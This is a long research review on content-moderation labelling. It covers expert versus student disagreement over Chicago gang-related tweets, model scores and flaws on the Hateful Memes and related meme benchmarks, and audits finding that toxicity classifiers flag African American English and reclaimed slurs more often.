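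The students were two women in their early twenties, one African American and one white. In training, they learned about the city's geography and gang rivalries, spent a week reading the accounts of 20 users, and practised on 100 tweets, with a trainer checking their work. They then followed a procedure called Contextual Analysis of Social Media (CASM). The annotator first writes down what a tweet seems to mean without context, which brings out her own assumptions. Next she looks up unfamiliar words and emojis and examines the author, the author's contacts, any offline events behind the tweet, and the replies. Finally, she compares her two readings, notes the evidence for any change, and chooses a label.

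Much of the students' training material came from an earlier pair of experts. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018) describe hiring two young men who had left gangs, one Black and one Latino, to explain tweets from the same network. At first the men left out vital information because they did not realise that outsiders lacked it. The gaps became clear when the men labelled tweets with people who did not know the neighbourhood.

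The two men could easily pass on some of what they knew. They explained that a clapping-hands emoji can stand for shooting someone and that "lacking" means being caught off guard, often without a gun. A student later used both facts to interpret a tweet that neither man had seen. The men also recognised an apparent comment on a killing as lyrics by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. A program for labelling parts of speech that drew on their explanations labelled 89.8% of words correctly, compared with 81.5% for one designed for Twitter in general.

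### The experts saw more aggression

The table gives the share of tweets that each annotator placed in each category.

| Annotator | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 2.9% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Student 2 | 4.8% | 15.3% | 17.2% |
| Expert 1 | 13.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| Expert 2 | 20.3% | 11.8% | 12.3% |

To compare the groups, Patton and colleagues merged the labels within each pair, so that a tweet counted as aggressive for the experts if either of them had labelled it aggressive. The groups disagreed about aggression on 19% of the tweets. In about 95% of those cases, the experts had labelled the tweet aggressive and the students had not.

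The published percentages imply that about 330 tweets were labelled aggressive only by experts, about 20 only by students, and about 100 by both. For the Chicago classifier, a tweet counted as aggressive if any one annotator labelled it that way, so nearly all of its 457 aggressive examples had that label from at least one expert. The students' labels alone would have produced about 120 such examples. A classifier that matched the students' labels perfectly would have missed about three quarters of the tweets that either expert labelled aggressive.

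The experts also agreed with each other more closely than the students did, once chance is taken into account. On aggression, the correlation was 0.54 between the experts' labels and 0.23 between the students', where 1 means identical labels and 0 means no relation. For loss and substance use, every correlation within or between the groups was at least 0.66.

The experts were more consistent than the students in identifying aggressive tweets, although raw agreement alone would suggest the opposite. The students gave different answers on aggression for 5.7% of tweets and the experts for 13.4%, but the students' rate was low mainly because they hardly ever saw aggression. Of the roughly 120 tweets that at least one student marked as aggressive, both marked fewer than 20. The experts both marked about 190 of roughly 440, so they still disagreed on more than half of the tweets that either one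 found aggressive.

### Faces, places and hand signs

A researcher interviewed each expert about 40 tweets to find out what the expert saw in them. The expert had labelled half of these tweets differently from everyone else. On the other half, the experts had agreed with each other but not with the students. The interviews covered about a tenth of all the disagreements.

Blandfort and colleagues report that the most common cause of disagreement was knowing someone in the picture, including the person's reputation and gang, and whether they were dead or in prison. Both experts immediately recognised the hand-drawn faces in one image as local rappers who had been killed. One expert labelled a tweet as loss because she recognised a handmade card as the kind that people make in prison and send home. Both also identified a house with a line of people outside as a place that sold drugs.

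The groups disagreed about aggression on 42% of the 572 tweets with a hand gesture in the picture, compared with about 9% of the rest. Gesture tweets made up less than a third of the set but accounted for nearly 70% of the disagreements about aggression. The experts distinguished between "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows allegiance, and "throwing down" the sign, which insults the gang.

Local knowledge could also make a picture seem less threatening. The students considered a raised middle finger disrespectful, while the experts considered it neutral. The experts knew the signs but still disagreed with each other on 29% of the gesture tweets.

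Patton and colleagues conclude that adding non-expert annotators would probably not have revealed the role of gestures. A hand gesture did not make either student significantly more likely to call a tweet aggressive, and it did not make the students disagree with each other. Taking a majority vote among more annotators, the usual remedy for unreliable labels, works when people make different mistakes, because those tend to cancel out. If other outsiders are equally unaware of what the signs mean, ten of them will give the same wrong answer, and their agreement will make it look more certain.

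Disagreements about substance use mostly went the other way, with the students saying yes and the experts saying no in about 70% of them. When the picture contained a joint, the groups disagreed on a quarter of the tweets, and the students said yes in about 95% of those cases. The experts apparently did not think that a visible joint made the tweet about drugs. Handguns had a similar effect on the substance use labels, which Patton and colleagues attribute to what a gun in a picture of young African Americans meant to the students.

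The students also sometimes missed that "asl" was a phonetic spelling of "as hell". One student would label a tweet as substance use because of a Styrofoam cup, which might hold lean, while the other would not.

### Why the groups differed

Patton and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap in aggression labels. The first is that missing a threat is a minor mistake for a student, but for an expert it could mean the death of someone they know, so experts have good reason to mark doubtful cases as aggression. The second is that the students may have played down aggression to avoid adding to the stigma on young people of colour.

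The second explanation fits the substance use results poorly. Drug use is also a stereotype about these young people, yet the students saw more of it than the experts did, especially when a joint or a gun was visible. Neither explanation accounts for why disagreements were concentrated in gesture tweets, a pattern that seems to reflect a difference in knowledge. The three causes can operate together, and the study was not designed to separate them.

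The two groups may also have disagreed because they were prepared differently. The experts used their own idea of aggression, while the students had learned the project's categories and a procedure that made them consider alternative meanings, so some of the gap may come from different definitions. Speed may also have contributed, since the experts admitted in the interviews that they had sometimes clicked the wrong label.

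With only two people in each group, it's hard to tell whether a resident's judgements are typical of residents or particular to that person. The study's confidence intervals account for variation in the sample of tweets but not in the choice of annotators. Expert 2 labelled 50% more tweets as aggressive than Expert 1 did, and a third expert's count might have fallen well outside that range. Frey and colleagues had the same problem with their pair, whose interpretations sometimes conflicted because the men had different ties to their neighbourhoods and gangs. They considered using focus groups and suggested that a post may have no single right meaning. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), on reclaimed language, warns that even comparing insiders with outsiders treats the insiders as more alike than they are.

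The team collected these labels for outreach workers, not for moderators. If a platform deleted posts based on the experts' labels, it would remove more posts by young people in these neighbourhoods than if it used the students' labels, and it could cite local experts to defend the deletions.

### Predicting which tweets people will dispute

Experts' time is scarce, so Patton and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict which tweets the two groups would label differently. A tweet counted as a disagreement if the groups differed on any of the three categories. They trained the model on the tweets labelled first and tested it on the later ones. After 50 training tweets, a version that used just the nine visual concepts, such as handguns and hand gestures, reached an F1 of about 0.55, compared with about 0.25 for random guessing at the actual rate of disagreement.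 Adding the 500 most common words and emojis made the predictions worse, because the model learned coincidences in the training tweets.

The advantage is smaller than it appears from these two numbers. About a quarter of the tweets were in dispute, so a program that flagged every tweet would have a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.40. A rule that sent every tweet with a hand gesture to the experts would have an F1 of at least 0.47 on the full set. The model also relied on concepts that people had marked. The team's object detector often missed hand gestures and marijuana joints in the Twitter images, so a fully automatic version would probably do worse.

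Patton and colleagues propose using such a model to choose which tweets experts should label, and then using the experts' labels to train other annotators or content moderators. They also suggest that platforms discuss moderators' disagreements in training sessions. The model can learn where outsiders go wrong only because experts have labelled some of the same tweets. Labelling fifty tweets takes little work, but Frey and colleagues found that conflicts between gangs change constantly, so the experts would have to keep supplying new examples.

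### Training on labels that disagree

The one-vote rule kept the experts' judgement but discarded how many annotators agreed with it. Blandfort and colleagues planned to treat expert and student labels differently in later work. Another option is to train on soft labels, which record the share of annotators who said yes. A tweet that one of four annotators calls aggressive gets a target of 0.25, and one that all four call aggressive gets 1.

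*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews more than 110 works on annotator disagreement and describes a shift from removing it as noise to predicting it. The survey cites the Chicago comparison as evidence that lived experience affects interpretation, but also warns against assuming a person's group determines their labels. Some disagreement is noise, though. In one study the survey covers, annotators contradicted their own answers about 25% of the time.

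The results of a competition reported in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) support the warning about groups. Fifteen teams tried to predict either the spread of labels or each annotator's own label. The top system gave a language model examples of how the annotator had labelled other texts. These greatly improved its predictions, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. If the same held in Chicago, a model would need an expert's past labels to predict his new ones, and a description of him as a young Black man from the city would help little.

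Even with such examples, individual judgements were hard to predict. When predicting each annotator's irony labels in nine languages, the top system got 28.9% wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. The competition covered only text, none of its four tasks concerned harmful posts, and every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data.

Sexist memes provide a test with both images and text. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026) reports that the six annotators for each meme in the 2025 edition of a competition called EXIST agreed only weakly on whether it was sexist (a kappa of 0.28). In *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the spread of labels. Their system ranked first at predicting that spread for the type of sexism and fourth for whether a meme was sexist.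 When it had to give definite answers, it ranked eighth and fourteenth, respectively. The team simply used a threshold of 0.5 to turn scores into answers, so a better threshold might have helped, but a platform needs a definite answer to decide whether to delete a meme.

In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, soft labels brought the models' predictions closer to the annotators' views on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. The models were also poor at recognising which comments were contested, with an AUROC only 0.01 to 0.08 above that of a simple word-counting method.

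Other researchers use disagreement to decide which posts a person should see, much as Patton and colleagues proposed. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found that an item's content alone predicts moderately well how much people's ratings will vary, and suggested assigning more annotators to the items likely to divide them. However, its models often underestimated disagreement on items where people held opposing views.

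Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, had five copies of a language model judge 1,000 comments. Each copy had different instructions, such as to focus on harm or on free expression. They then compared the copies' decisions and how similar their stated reasons were. This method achieved an AUROC of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.59 at identifying the quarter of comments that most divided human annotators. Measuring how evenly the copies' votes split achieved 0.66 and 0.50.

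Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that five copies of one model are likely to share its gaps in knowledge. If the model had not learned that a sign thrown down was an insult, all five copies would probably classify the picture as harmless, and no expert would see it. Relying on a single model's confidence can be even worse. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) found that a model can be more confident about posts that people disagree on, so a platform that sends reviewers only low-confidence posts may keep satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language from them.

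## The Hateful Memes benchmark and what models score on it now

Unlike the Chicago tweets, several collections of labelled memes are open to other researchers. The best known is the Hateful Memes dataset, 10,000 memes that Facebook released in 2020. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues built it so that a classifier would need both the picture and the words (*The Hateful Memes Challenge*, 2020). In 2026, the best fine-tuned models classify its test memes almost as accurately as trained people did. General vision-language models that receive only instructions score at least eight points lower.

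### Near-copies with opposite labels

Kiela and colleagues started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and pictures that weren't memes left 162,000. Annotators then dropped memes that were not in English, contained slurs, or broke other rules, such as those against nudity and calls to violence. About 46,000 remained. For copyright reasons, the annotators rebuilt each meme with a stock photograph from Getty Images, and discarded it if no photograph preserved the meaning. Each finished meme took an average of 27 minutes.

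Other annotators then rated the new memes. The team defined hate as a direct or indirect attack on people because of a characteristic such as race, religion, caste, sex, disability or immigration status. Attacks included violent or dehumanising speech, claims that a group is inferior, calls to exclude it, and mockery of hate crimes. Attacks on terrorist organisations did not count, nor did insults to celebrities unless they concerned one of these characteristics. Experts settled serious disagreements, and the team dropped a meme if the experts disagreed too.

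For each hateful meme, the annotators tried to make "benign confounders", harmless near-copies that change only the image or only the text. Suppose a meme shows a flock of sheep with the caption "Here come the Ruritanians", an imaginary nationality. It is mildly hateful under the definition because it compares a nationality to animals. Replacing the sheep with a football team walking onto the pitch would make the meme harmless, and so would keeping the sheep and changing the caption to "Here comes the wool".

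A text-only classifier gives both memes about Ruritanians the same score, so it must get one wrong, and an image-only classifier has the same problem with the two sheep memes. An additive model can get all three right by giving high scores to pictures of sheep and to mentions of Ruritanians, but it will also flag a picture of sheep with the caption "Ruritanian farmers win prize".

In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only when the text and picture are combined, and another 10% are hateful in the text or the picture alone, nearly always the text. Another 40% are confounders, which are hateful memes made harmless by changing the image in half of them and the text in the other half. The last 10% are other harmless memes. Since half the memes are hateful, random guessing gets about 50% right.

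### Scores since 2020

A separate group of trained annotators classified 84.7% of the test memes correctly. The best model that Kiela and colleagues tried, a version of VisualBERT pretrained on captioned images, got 69.5%, with an AUROC of 0.75. A text model alone got 62.8%, and image models alone got about 53%. Averaging the scores of a text model and an image model gave 63.2%, barely better than text alone, as expected of an additive model on this test.

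Facebook then held a competition with 3,173 participants and a new set of test memes. In *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches*, Velioglu and Rose (2020) report that they came third with an AUROC of 0.811 and an accuracy of 76.5%. In *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes*, Lippe, Holla and colleagues (2020) describe combining several models and training on extra copies of the confounders, which earned them fourth place with an AUROC of 0.805. According to Guo and colleagues, the winner scored above 0.80.

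The highest accuracy published since then appears to be 83.5%, from a system called ProKDA that Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Learn Before You Judge*. It starts from a small open VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which got only 63.4% when asked whether each meme was hateful. The training imitates the way people learn to label:

- The model first learns to explain the training memes, using background that GPT-4o has gathered from Wikipedia.
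- It then learns to answer just "yes" or "no".
- Finally, it practises on the training memes where its confidence was below 60%.

Training only on yes-or-no answers gave 75.6% accuracy. Learning the explanations first raised that to 81.9%, and the practice on uncertain memes added the rest. But training the model to write an explanation and a verdict in one answer gave only 72.0%. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO-HM*, had found the same weakness in earlier systems that explain before they decide. They got better results by first training a model on a written policy manual, then rewarding explanations that led to confident, correct verdicts.

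ProKDA scored 1.2 points below the human figure, and the human annotators' results varied from 83% to 87% between batches. The comparison slightly favours the model because it was trained on 8,500 labelled memes from the same source. ProKDA still missed memes with no obvious insult or target. One showed people with intellectual disabilities in a kitchen and used the words "vegetable soup" to mock them.

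The highest AUROC appears to be 0.911, with an accuracy of 82.1%. It comes from LMM-RGCL, which Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*. During training, the system looks up memes that resemble the current one, then moves the embeddings of those with the same label closer together and pushes those with the opposite label away. This method suits Hateful Memes because the dataset contains many near-copies with opposite labels.

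Prompted models, which get instructions but no training on the dataset, do worse. The best result Xu and colleagues list for such a model is 75.8%, from ALARM, which uses a VLM ten times the size of ProKDA's to draw lessons from memes it has already seen. In *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) got 74.2% from GPT-5-mini without giving it any examples. The table lists these scores as published, but the papers did not all use the same test memes or measures.

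| System | How it was adapted | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | AUROC | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained annotators | | 84.7% | | | Kiela and colleagues |
| VisualBERT, 2020 | Fine-tuned | 69.5% | | 0.75 | Kiela and colleagues |
| ProKDA | Fine-tuned | 83.5% | 0.83 | | Xu and colleagues |
| LMM-RGCL | Fine-tuned | 82.1% | | 0.91 | Mei, Chen and colleagues |
| ExPO-HM | Fine-tuned | | 0.81 | | Xu and colleagues |
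| ALARM | Prompted | 75.8% | 0.76 | | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-5-mini | Prompted | 74.2% | 0.74 | | Bhaskar and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 65.0% | | | Mei, Chen and colleagues |

Small differences in scores between papers mean little. In *MemeTAG*, Sharma and Patil (2026) claim the state of the art with an accuracy of 74.1% and an AUROC of 0.82, but several existing systems had already scored much higher. They report an AUROC of 0.76 for HateCLIPper, an older system built on CLIP, while Mei, Chen and colleagues report 0.86 and *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) reports 0.81 on a pooled test set of 3,140 memes. That last paper also notes that researchers test on different parts of the dataset. It attributes the lower scores of two earlier systems to its stricter procedure, which used separate validation memes, not the test memes, to choose which version of each model to test.

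These comparisons leave out the strongest general models of late 2026, so prompting may now work better than the table suggests. The closest evidence comes from HarMeme, a set of memes about COVID-19. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested several prompted models on its 354 test memes, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, got 78.8% right with an AUROC of 0.78. SHIELD, the fine-tuned system in *Unpacking Hateful Memes*, got 89.4% right with an AUROC of 0.94 on the same benchmark. The labels probably explain some of that gap. HarMeme counts a meme about drinking disinfectant as harmful even though it attacks nobody. A fine-tuned model can learn that convention from examples, while a prompted one has to infer it.

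This advantage can vanish when the memes change. Mei, Chen and colleagues used standard fine-tuning to train LLaVA, a VLM, on Hateful Memes and tested it on HarMeme, where it got 48.5% right. The same model got 79.1% after fine-tuning on HarMeme itself. LMM-RGCL, trained on Hateful Memes, got 81.9% on HarMeme when it could look up similar labelled memes and use their labels as votes. A platform could use that method to keep up with new memes without retraining, as long as someone keeps labelling examples.

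### The memes that models get wrong

An overall score does not show which kinds of meme cause the errors, so Bhaskar and colleagues made a test that varies one thing at a time. Four researchers created 500 basic memes around 25 devices, such as sarcasm, disguised slurs and visual metaphors, and adapted each one to ten groups, including Muslims, white people, women and disabled people. If a model detects a joke about one group but misses the same joke about another, the device cannot have caused the difference.

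Models that did well on Hateful Memes did very badly on FBHM. Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on Hateful Memes, had a macro-F1 of 0.74 on that dataset and 0.46 on FBHM. GPT-5-mini fell from 0.74 to 0.50. Two thirds of the FBHM test memes are hateful, so flipping a coin would give a macro-F1 of about 0.49.

The models missed hate that was disguised or framed as kindness. Some memes referred to Black and white people by the computer codes for those colours, and others presented an insult as compassion or as praise for "opposite day". The largest group of false alarms came from harmless memes with distorted lettering, in which the models could apparently read the name of the group but not the friendly words around it. The models also flagged counterspeech, which is speech that objects to hate, such as "Stop calling Ruritanians sheep", because it puts the name of a group next to hostile words. Bhaskar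 and colleagues consider this the most serious error for fairness, and they found it in every model whose errors they analysed.

The researchers conclude that the models had learned shortcuts from the older datasets. That is plausible, but the researchers chose devices that existing models were known to handle badly, so the low scores are partly due to the test's design. The test also doesn't measure how often such memes appear on a platform. Because each basic meme has ten versions, a model can lose ten points for failing on one joke.

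Without changing Qwen3-VL-8B's weights, Bhaskar and colleagues learned a set of numbers to add to its internal activations at each layer. Using 500 training memes, all based on 50 originals, they raised its macro-F1 on FBHM from 0.46 to 0.73 and slightly improved its score on Hateful Memes. Putting 32 examples in the prompt raised its macro-F1 on FBHM only to 0.49. The model may therefore have already been able to recognise much of this hate but put the boundary between hateful and non-hateful memes in the wrong place. However, the same four people made the training and test memes, so some of the gain may come from learning their habits.

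*Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines the explanations that four small vision-language models gave for their verdicts on 500 memes from the Hateful Memes validation set, half of them hateful. Qwen2-7B had the highest precision, 0.70, but found only 34% of the hateful memes. Three worked examples barely changed its scores (0.71 and 32%). GPT-4o mini was nearly as precise and found 51% of the hateful memes, or 57% with the examples.

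Qwen2-7B tended to take memes literally. One meme paired the words "family trip in Mexico" with a picture of a distressed immigrant family. The model correctly described a border agent and a group of likely immigrants, but called the meme a humorous take on a family trip. Two other models flagged a neutral meme, apparently because it contained the word "Jewish".

Some correct verdicts came with wrong explanations. GPT-4o mini flagged a racist meme about Black children but cited a harmless part of the caption instead of the racist part. LLaVA flagged a misogynistic meme but cited a phrase that was not in it. A reviewer who relied on these explanations could easily overturn a correct flag. All four models are old by 2026 standards, but GPT-5-mini made similar mistakes on FBHM, especially with irony and with words that only sound hostile.

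### Rude memes and intolerant memes

Many of these errors also depend on what the labels count as harmful. Herrmann and colleagues relabelled about a fifth of the Hateful Memes dataset, separating a rude tone (incivility) from attacks on groups or pluralism (intolerance). For example, "Only an idiot would vote for this budget" is merely uncivil, while "Ruritanians are charming people, but they shouldn't be allowed to vote" is intolerant despite its polite tone.

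Of the relabelled memes, 31% were both uncivil and intolerant, 13% were only uncivil, 6% were only intolerant, and 50% were neither. The original "hateful" label covered most identity-based intolerance but missed much of the political intolerance and most of the incivility. A platform that bans attacks on groups but tolerates incivility would want to keep the 13% and remove the 6%, but a single label for hate does not distinguish between them.

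Training on the finer labels also narrowed the gap between the two kinds of error. Herrmann and colleagues subtracted the false positive rate (the share of harmless memes a model wrongly flags) from the false negative rate (the share of harmful memes it misses). LLaVA trained on the original labels had a gap of 0.74, so it missed harmful memes at a much higher rate than it wrongly flagged harmless ones. With the finer labels, its gap fell to 0.42. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gap fell from 0.54 to 0.28.

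A model can narrow the gap just by flagging more of everything, so a smaller gap is not always an improvement. The finer labels may encourage this because they give the model more positive examples to train on. Half of the relabelled memes were uncivil, intolerant or both, while only 35% had the original "hateful" label. Lowering the old model's threshold might have had a similar effect. But Herrmann and colleagues found that training on both kinds of label together improved overall performance, which a lower threshold alone would not explain.

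Equal error rates would not suit most platforms because harmless posts greatly outnumber harmful ones. A model that tends to miss harmful posts rather than flag harmless ones, as these did with the original labels, may be better for automatic deletion. The finer labels look more useful when people check the flagged posts, since a reviewer can dismiss a meme that is only rude.

### From the benchmark to a platform

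A high score can be an artefact of the data. Harm-P, a collection of memes about American politics, contained many duplicates, and some memes appeared in both the training and test sets, so a model could get those right by memorising them. In the comparison by Mei, Chen and colleagues, a system called ExplainHM got 90.7% on Harm-P and HateCLIPper got 87.6%. After *Unpacking Hateful Memes* removed the duplicates, ExplainHM got 59.0% and HateCLIPper 63.9%. Always giving the more common answer would have got 51%. The duplicates may not explain the whole drop, because the new tests also used less training data and a stricter way of choosing the final model. Even so, the best system in the new tests got only 67.6%, so the task is further from solved than the earlier scores suggested.

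Kiela and colleagues removed duplicates from their source images, so Hateful Memes should be less exposed to this problem. But its test labels have since become public. The web data used to train a recent VLM may include some of the test memes and their labels, and the scores above don't rule that out.

The memes also differ from what people post. The filtering removed slurs and calls to violence, so the test leaves out some of the easiest hate to detect and some of the most dangerous. It also removed memes whose meaning no stock photograph could preserve, which probably includes many that depend on a particular person's face. In the Chicago tweets, knowing the person in the picture was the most common reason annotators disagreed. The dataset also omits memes on which the experts disagreed, although a platform has to decide those too. It supplies the caption as typed text, whereas a platform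 has to read it from the image, sometimes in distorted lettering of the kind that caused model errors on FBHM.

Half of the test memes are hateful, far more than on any ordinary platform. If ProKDA's test errors were evenly divided between hateful and harmless memes, only about one in eleven of the memes it flagged would be hateful on a platform where 2% of memes are. That estimate is probably too low, because four fifths of the harmless test memes are confounders, designed to look hateful. The benchmark has too few ordinary memes to show how much better the classifier would do on them.

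The labels also come from one setting. The source memes circulated in American groups before mid-2020, their text is all in English, and the definition of hate resembles Facebook's rules at the time. A model can score well by learning what these annotators found hateful and still misjudge memes from other places or later dates. The attacked groups are also unevenly represented. Xu and colleagues count 1,078 training memes that attack a religion and 1,008 that attack a race, but only 255 about disability, so a model could be poor at recognising mockery of disabled people and still lose few points overall.

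Finally, Hateful Memes tests each meme without a surrounding post or conversation. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) tries to address part of this problem with a new set of 2,455 memes, on which it tests models with and without the text of the original post. Hateful Memes has no original posts because annotators made its memes for the test. The memes also have no real authors, so the dataset can show which groups a model fails to protect but not whose harmless posts it would take down.

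## Audits of text models by dialect and image models by race

Researchers have looked for bias in which harmless posts get flagged mainly by testing text filters on different dialects. Fewer have tested image models on faces of different races. A classifier that combines a text encoder with an image encoder could inherit errors from both, but few researchers have checked whether it does.

### How a dialect audit works

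Twitter did not publish its users' race, so to find tweets by Black Americans, most auditors use a model that Blodgett and colleagues released in 2016. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) explains that Blodgett's team matched tweets with a known location to census data on the racial make-up of each neighbourhood, and learned which words went with which population. For any new tweet, the model estimates how much of the language is typical of each group. An auditor might treat a tweet as African American English (AAE) if the share typical of Black Americans is at least 80%, and choose "white-aligned" tweets in the same way.

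The auditor then runs a classifier on both sets. If people have labelled the tweets as harmful or harmless, the auditor can compare false positive rates. Without labels, the auditor can only compare how often the classifier flags each set, and must assume that both contain about the same share of harmful tweets.

Another method is to write the same message in two dialects and compare the scores. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports such a test of Perspective, a toxicity filter from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which has the same meaning in African American English (AAE), a score of 95%. Matched sentences rule out differences in content, but they are written for the test, so they may not resemble what people post.

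### What the 2019 audits found

Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two collections of labelled tweets that are often used in hate speech research. The table shows the classifiers' results on tweets held back for testing. Each error rate is the share of tweets outside a category that the classifier wrongly put in it.

| | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| **Collection of 25,000 tweets** | | |
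| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Wrongly classed as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Wrongly classed as harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| **Collection of 100,000 tweets** | | |
| Accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Wrongly classed as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Wrongly classed as harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

In the smaller collection, the classifier was more accurate on AAE than on white-aligned English, even though it wrongly called AAE tweets offensive five times as often. Annotators had labelled 77% of that collection offensive, and the label was more common on AAE tweets, so the classifier could be right about most AAE tweets by calling nearly all of them offensive. The classifiers were also much more likely to pass a tweet that annotators had objected to if it was in white-aligned English.

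A difference in prevalence could explain some of the gap in false positive rates, but prevalence here depends on the annotators' labels. If they labeled harmless AAE tweets offensive, the classifier was scored as correct when it made the same mistake, and the true false positive rate is higher than 46.3%.

Sap and colleagues then ran both classifiers on 56 million other tweets. The classifiers labeled AAE tweets offensive or abusive about twice as often as white-aligned ones. On tweets by survey participants who had stated their race, the classifier trained on the smaller collection was 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American.

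Davidson and colleagues found similar gaps with five collections, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on each and ran it on 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote in AAE and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. The classifiers flagged the AAE tweets as harmful significantly more often in nine of eleven comparisons. One classified 17.3% of the AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets. The gap was much smaller for a classifier trained on another collection, which flagged 3.2% of the AAE tweets and 2.3% of the white-aligned tweets as harassment. Nobody had labelled the tweets in this test, so it measured how often the classifiers flagged tweets but not how often they were wrong.

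### Toxic-bert and five commercial services

The classifiers in both 2019 audits were research models. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a free model that developers can download, on 10,000 tweets in each dialect. On average, the model scored the AAE tweets 1.8 times as high for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate".

The average identity-hate scores were 0.046 and 0.005, both far below any threshold a platform would be likely to use, so the second ratio does not mean that toxic-bert would flag AAE tweets for identity hate 8.8 times as often. The average toxicity scores were 0.28 and 0.15. Half of the AAE tweets scored below about 0.05 for toxicity, so a minority with very high scores produced most of the difference.

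Ghimire also reports a higher false positive rate for AAE at every threshold except the extremes, but counted all 20,000 tweets as harmless, though some were presumably insults or threats. The two sets of tweets also differed in content, so the test cannot show that toxic-bert penalises people for saying the same thing in another dialect.

In one matched pair from the same work, a sentence about a Christian man pointing a gun at a woman scored 0.68 for toxicity, and the same sentence about a Muslim man scored 0.90. A platform with a threshold of 0.70 would flag only the second.

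In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues tested moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw by replacing words for marginalised groups with words for the corresponding majority and leaving the rest of the sentence alone. Sentences with the word "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts. Words for Black people and women made little difference, and words for Latino people usually lowered the score.

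The services also flagged many harmless posts written by people, including between 41% and 77% of those in HateXplain, a collection of short posts with a lot of explicit language. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people from another collection. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of those 200.

Perspective had the opposite problem on the same collection, ToxiGen, which contains mostly implicit hate. It flagged only 1.2% of harmless sentences but missed 75% of hateful sentences. Its AUROC was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful ones. Hartmann and colleagues criticise most of the providers for giving customers little guidance on setting the threshold.

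The auditors read 928 false positives to find their causes. Dialect accounted for 1% to 7% of each service's errors, neutral sentences that named a group for 6% to 27%, and factual descriptions for 9% to 35%. However, the auditors had not chosen their test data to study dialect, so these shares do not show how often the services flag harmless posts in African American English (AAE). A service that correctly classifies posts containing the word "Black" could still wrongly flag posts written in AAE.

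### Reclaimed slurs

Some communities use words that are slurs when outsiders say them. For example, many LGBTQ+ people call themselves "queer" with pride. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether five language models could recognise such uses.

The team began with tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles and picked out harmless-looking uses of slurs that Detoxify, the successor to toxic-bert, had scored as highly toxic. They removed the slur from each to make 109 templates, then filled the gap with eight LGBTQ+ slurs. Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged whether each post would be harmful if its author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and whether it would be harmful if the author did not.

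The models did worst on posts that showed signs of coming from a member of the group, such as those in which people used the slur for themselves. No model had an F1 above 0.24 on these posts, which is poor, but F1 also tends to be low when harmful posts are rare. If five of 100 such posts were harmful, a model that caught all five and wrongly flagged 30 others would have an F1 of 0.25. Its false positive rate would be 32%, which is bad for the people affected but less bad than the F1 suggests.

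The templates also came only from posts that Detoxify had scored as toxic, so the harmless posts in the test are the ones most likely to confuse a classifier. The test shows that the models often fail on these difficult cases, but it doesn't measure how often they would flag an ordinary post by a transgender user.

Hartmann and colleagues found reclaimed slurs among the errors of commercial services too. Reclaimed slurs accounted for 10% of OpenAI's false positives, 6% of Amazon's and 4% of Microsoft's. They accounted for none of the errors the researchers categorized from Google or Perspective, though Perspective's false positives included many other harmless uses of slurs.

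### Biased labels, keywords or too little data

One explanation for the dialect gap is that annotators misread AAE. Sap and colleagues tested this by asking online workers to rate 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the tweet, while others also saw its likely dialect or were asked to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often they answered "yes" when asked whether an AAE tweet was offensive.

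| What the workers knew | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced ratings of whether the tweet could offend anyone. Only the information about race significantly reduced how often workers were offended themselves. The wording of a labelling task can therefore affect how many AAE tweets are labelled offensive. The experiment does not prove that the new labels were more accurate, because some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. About 75% of all the workers were white.

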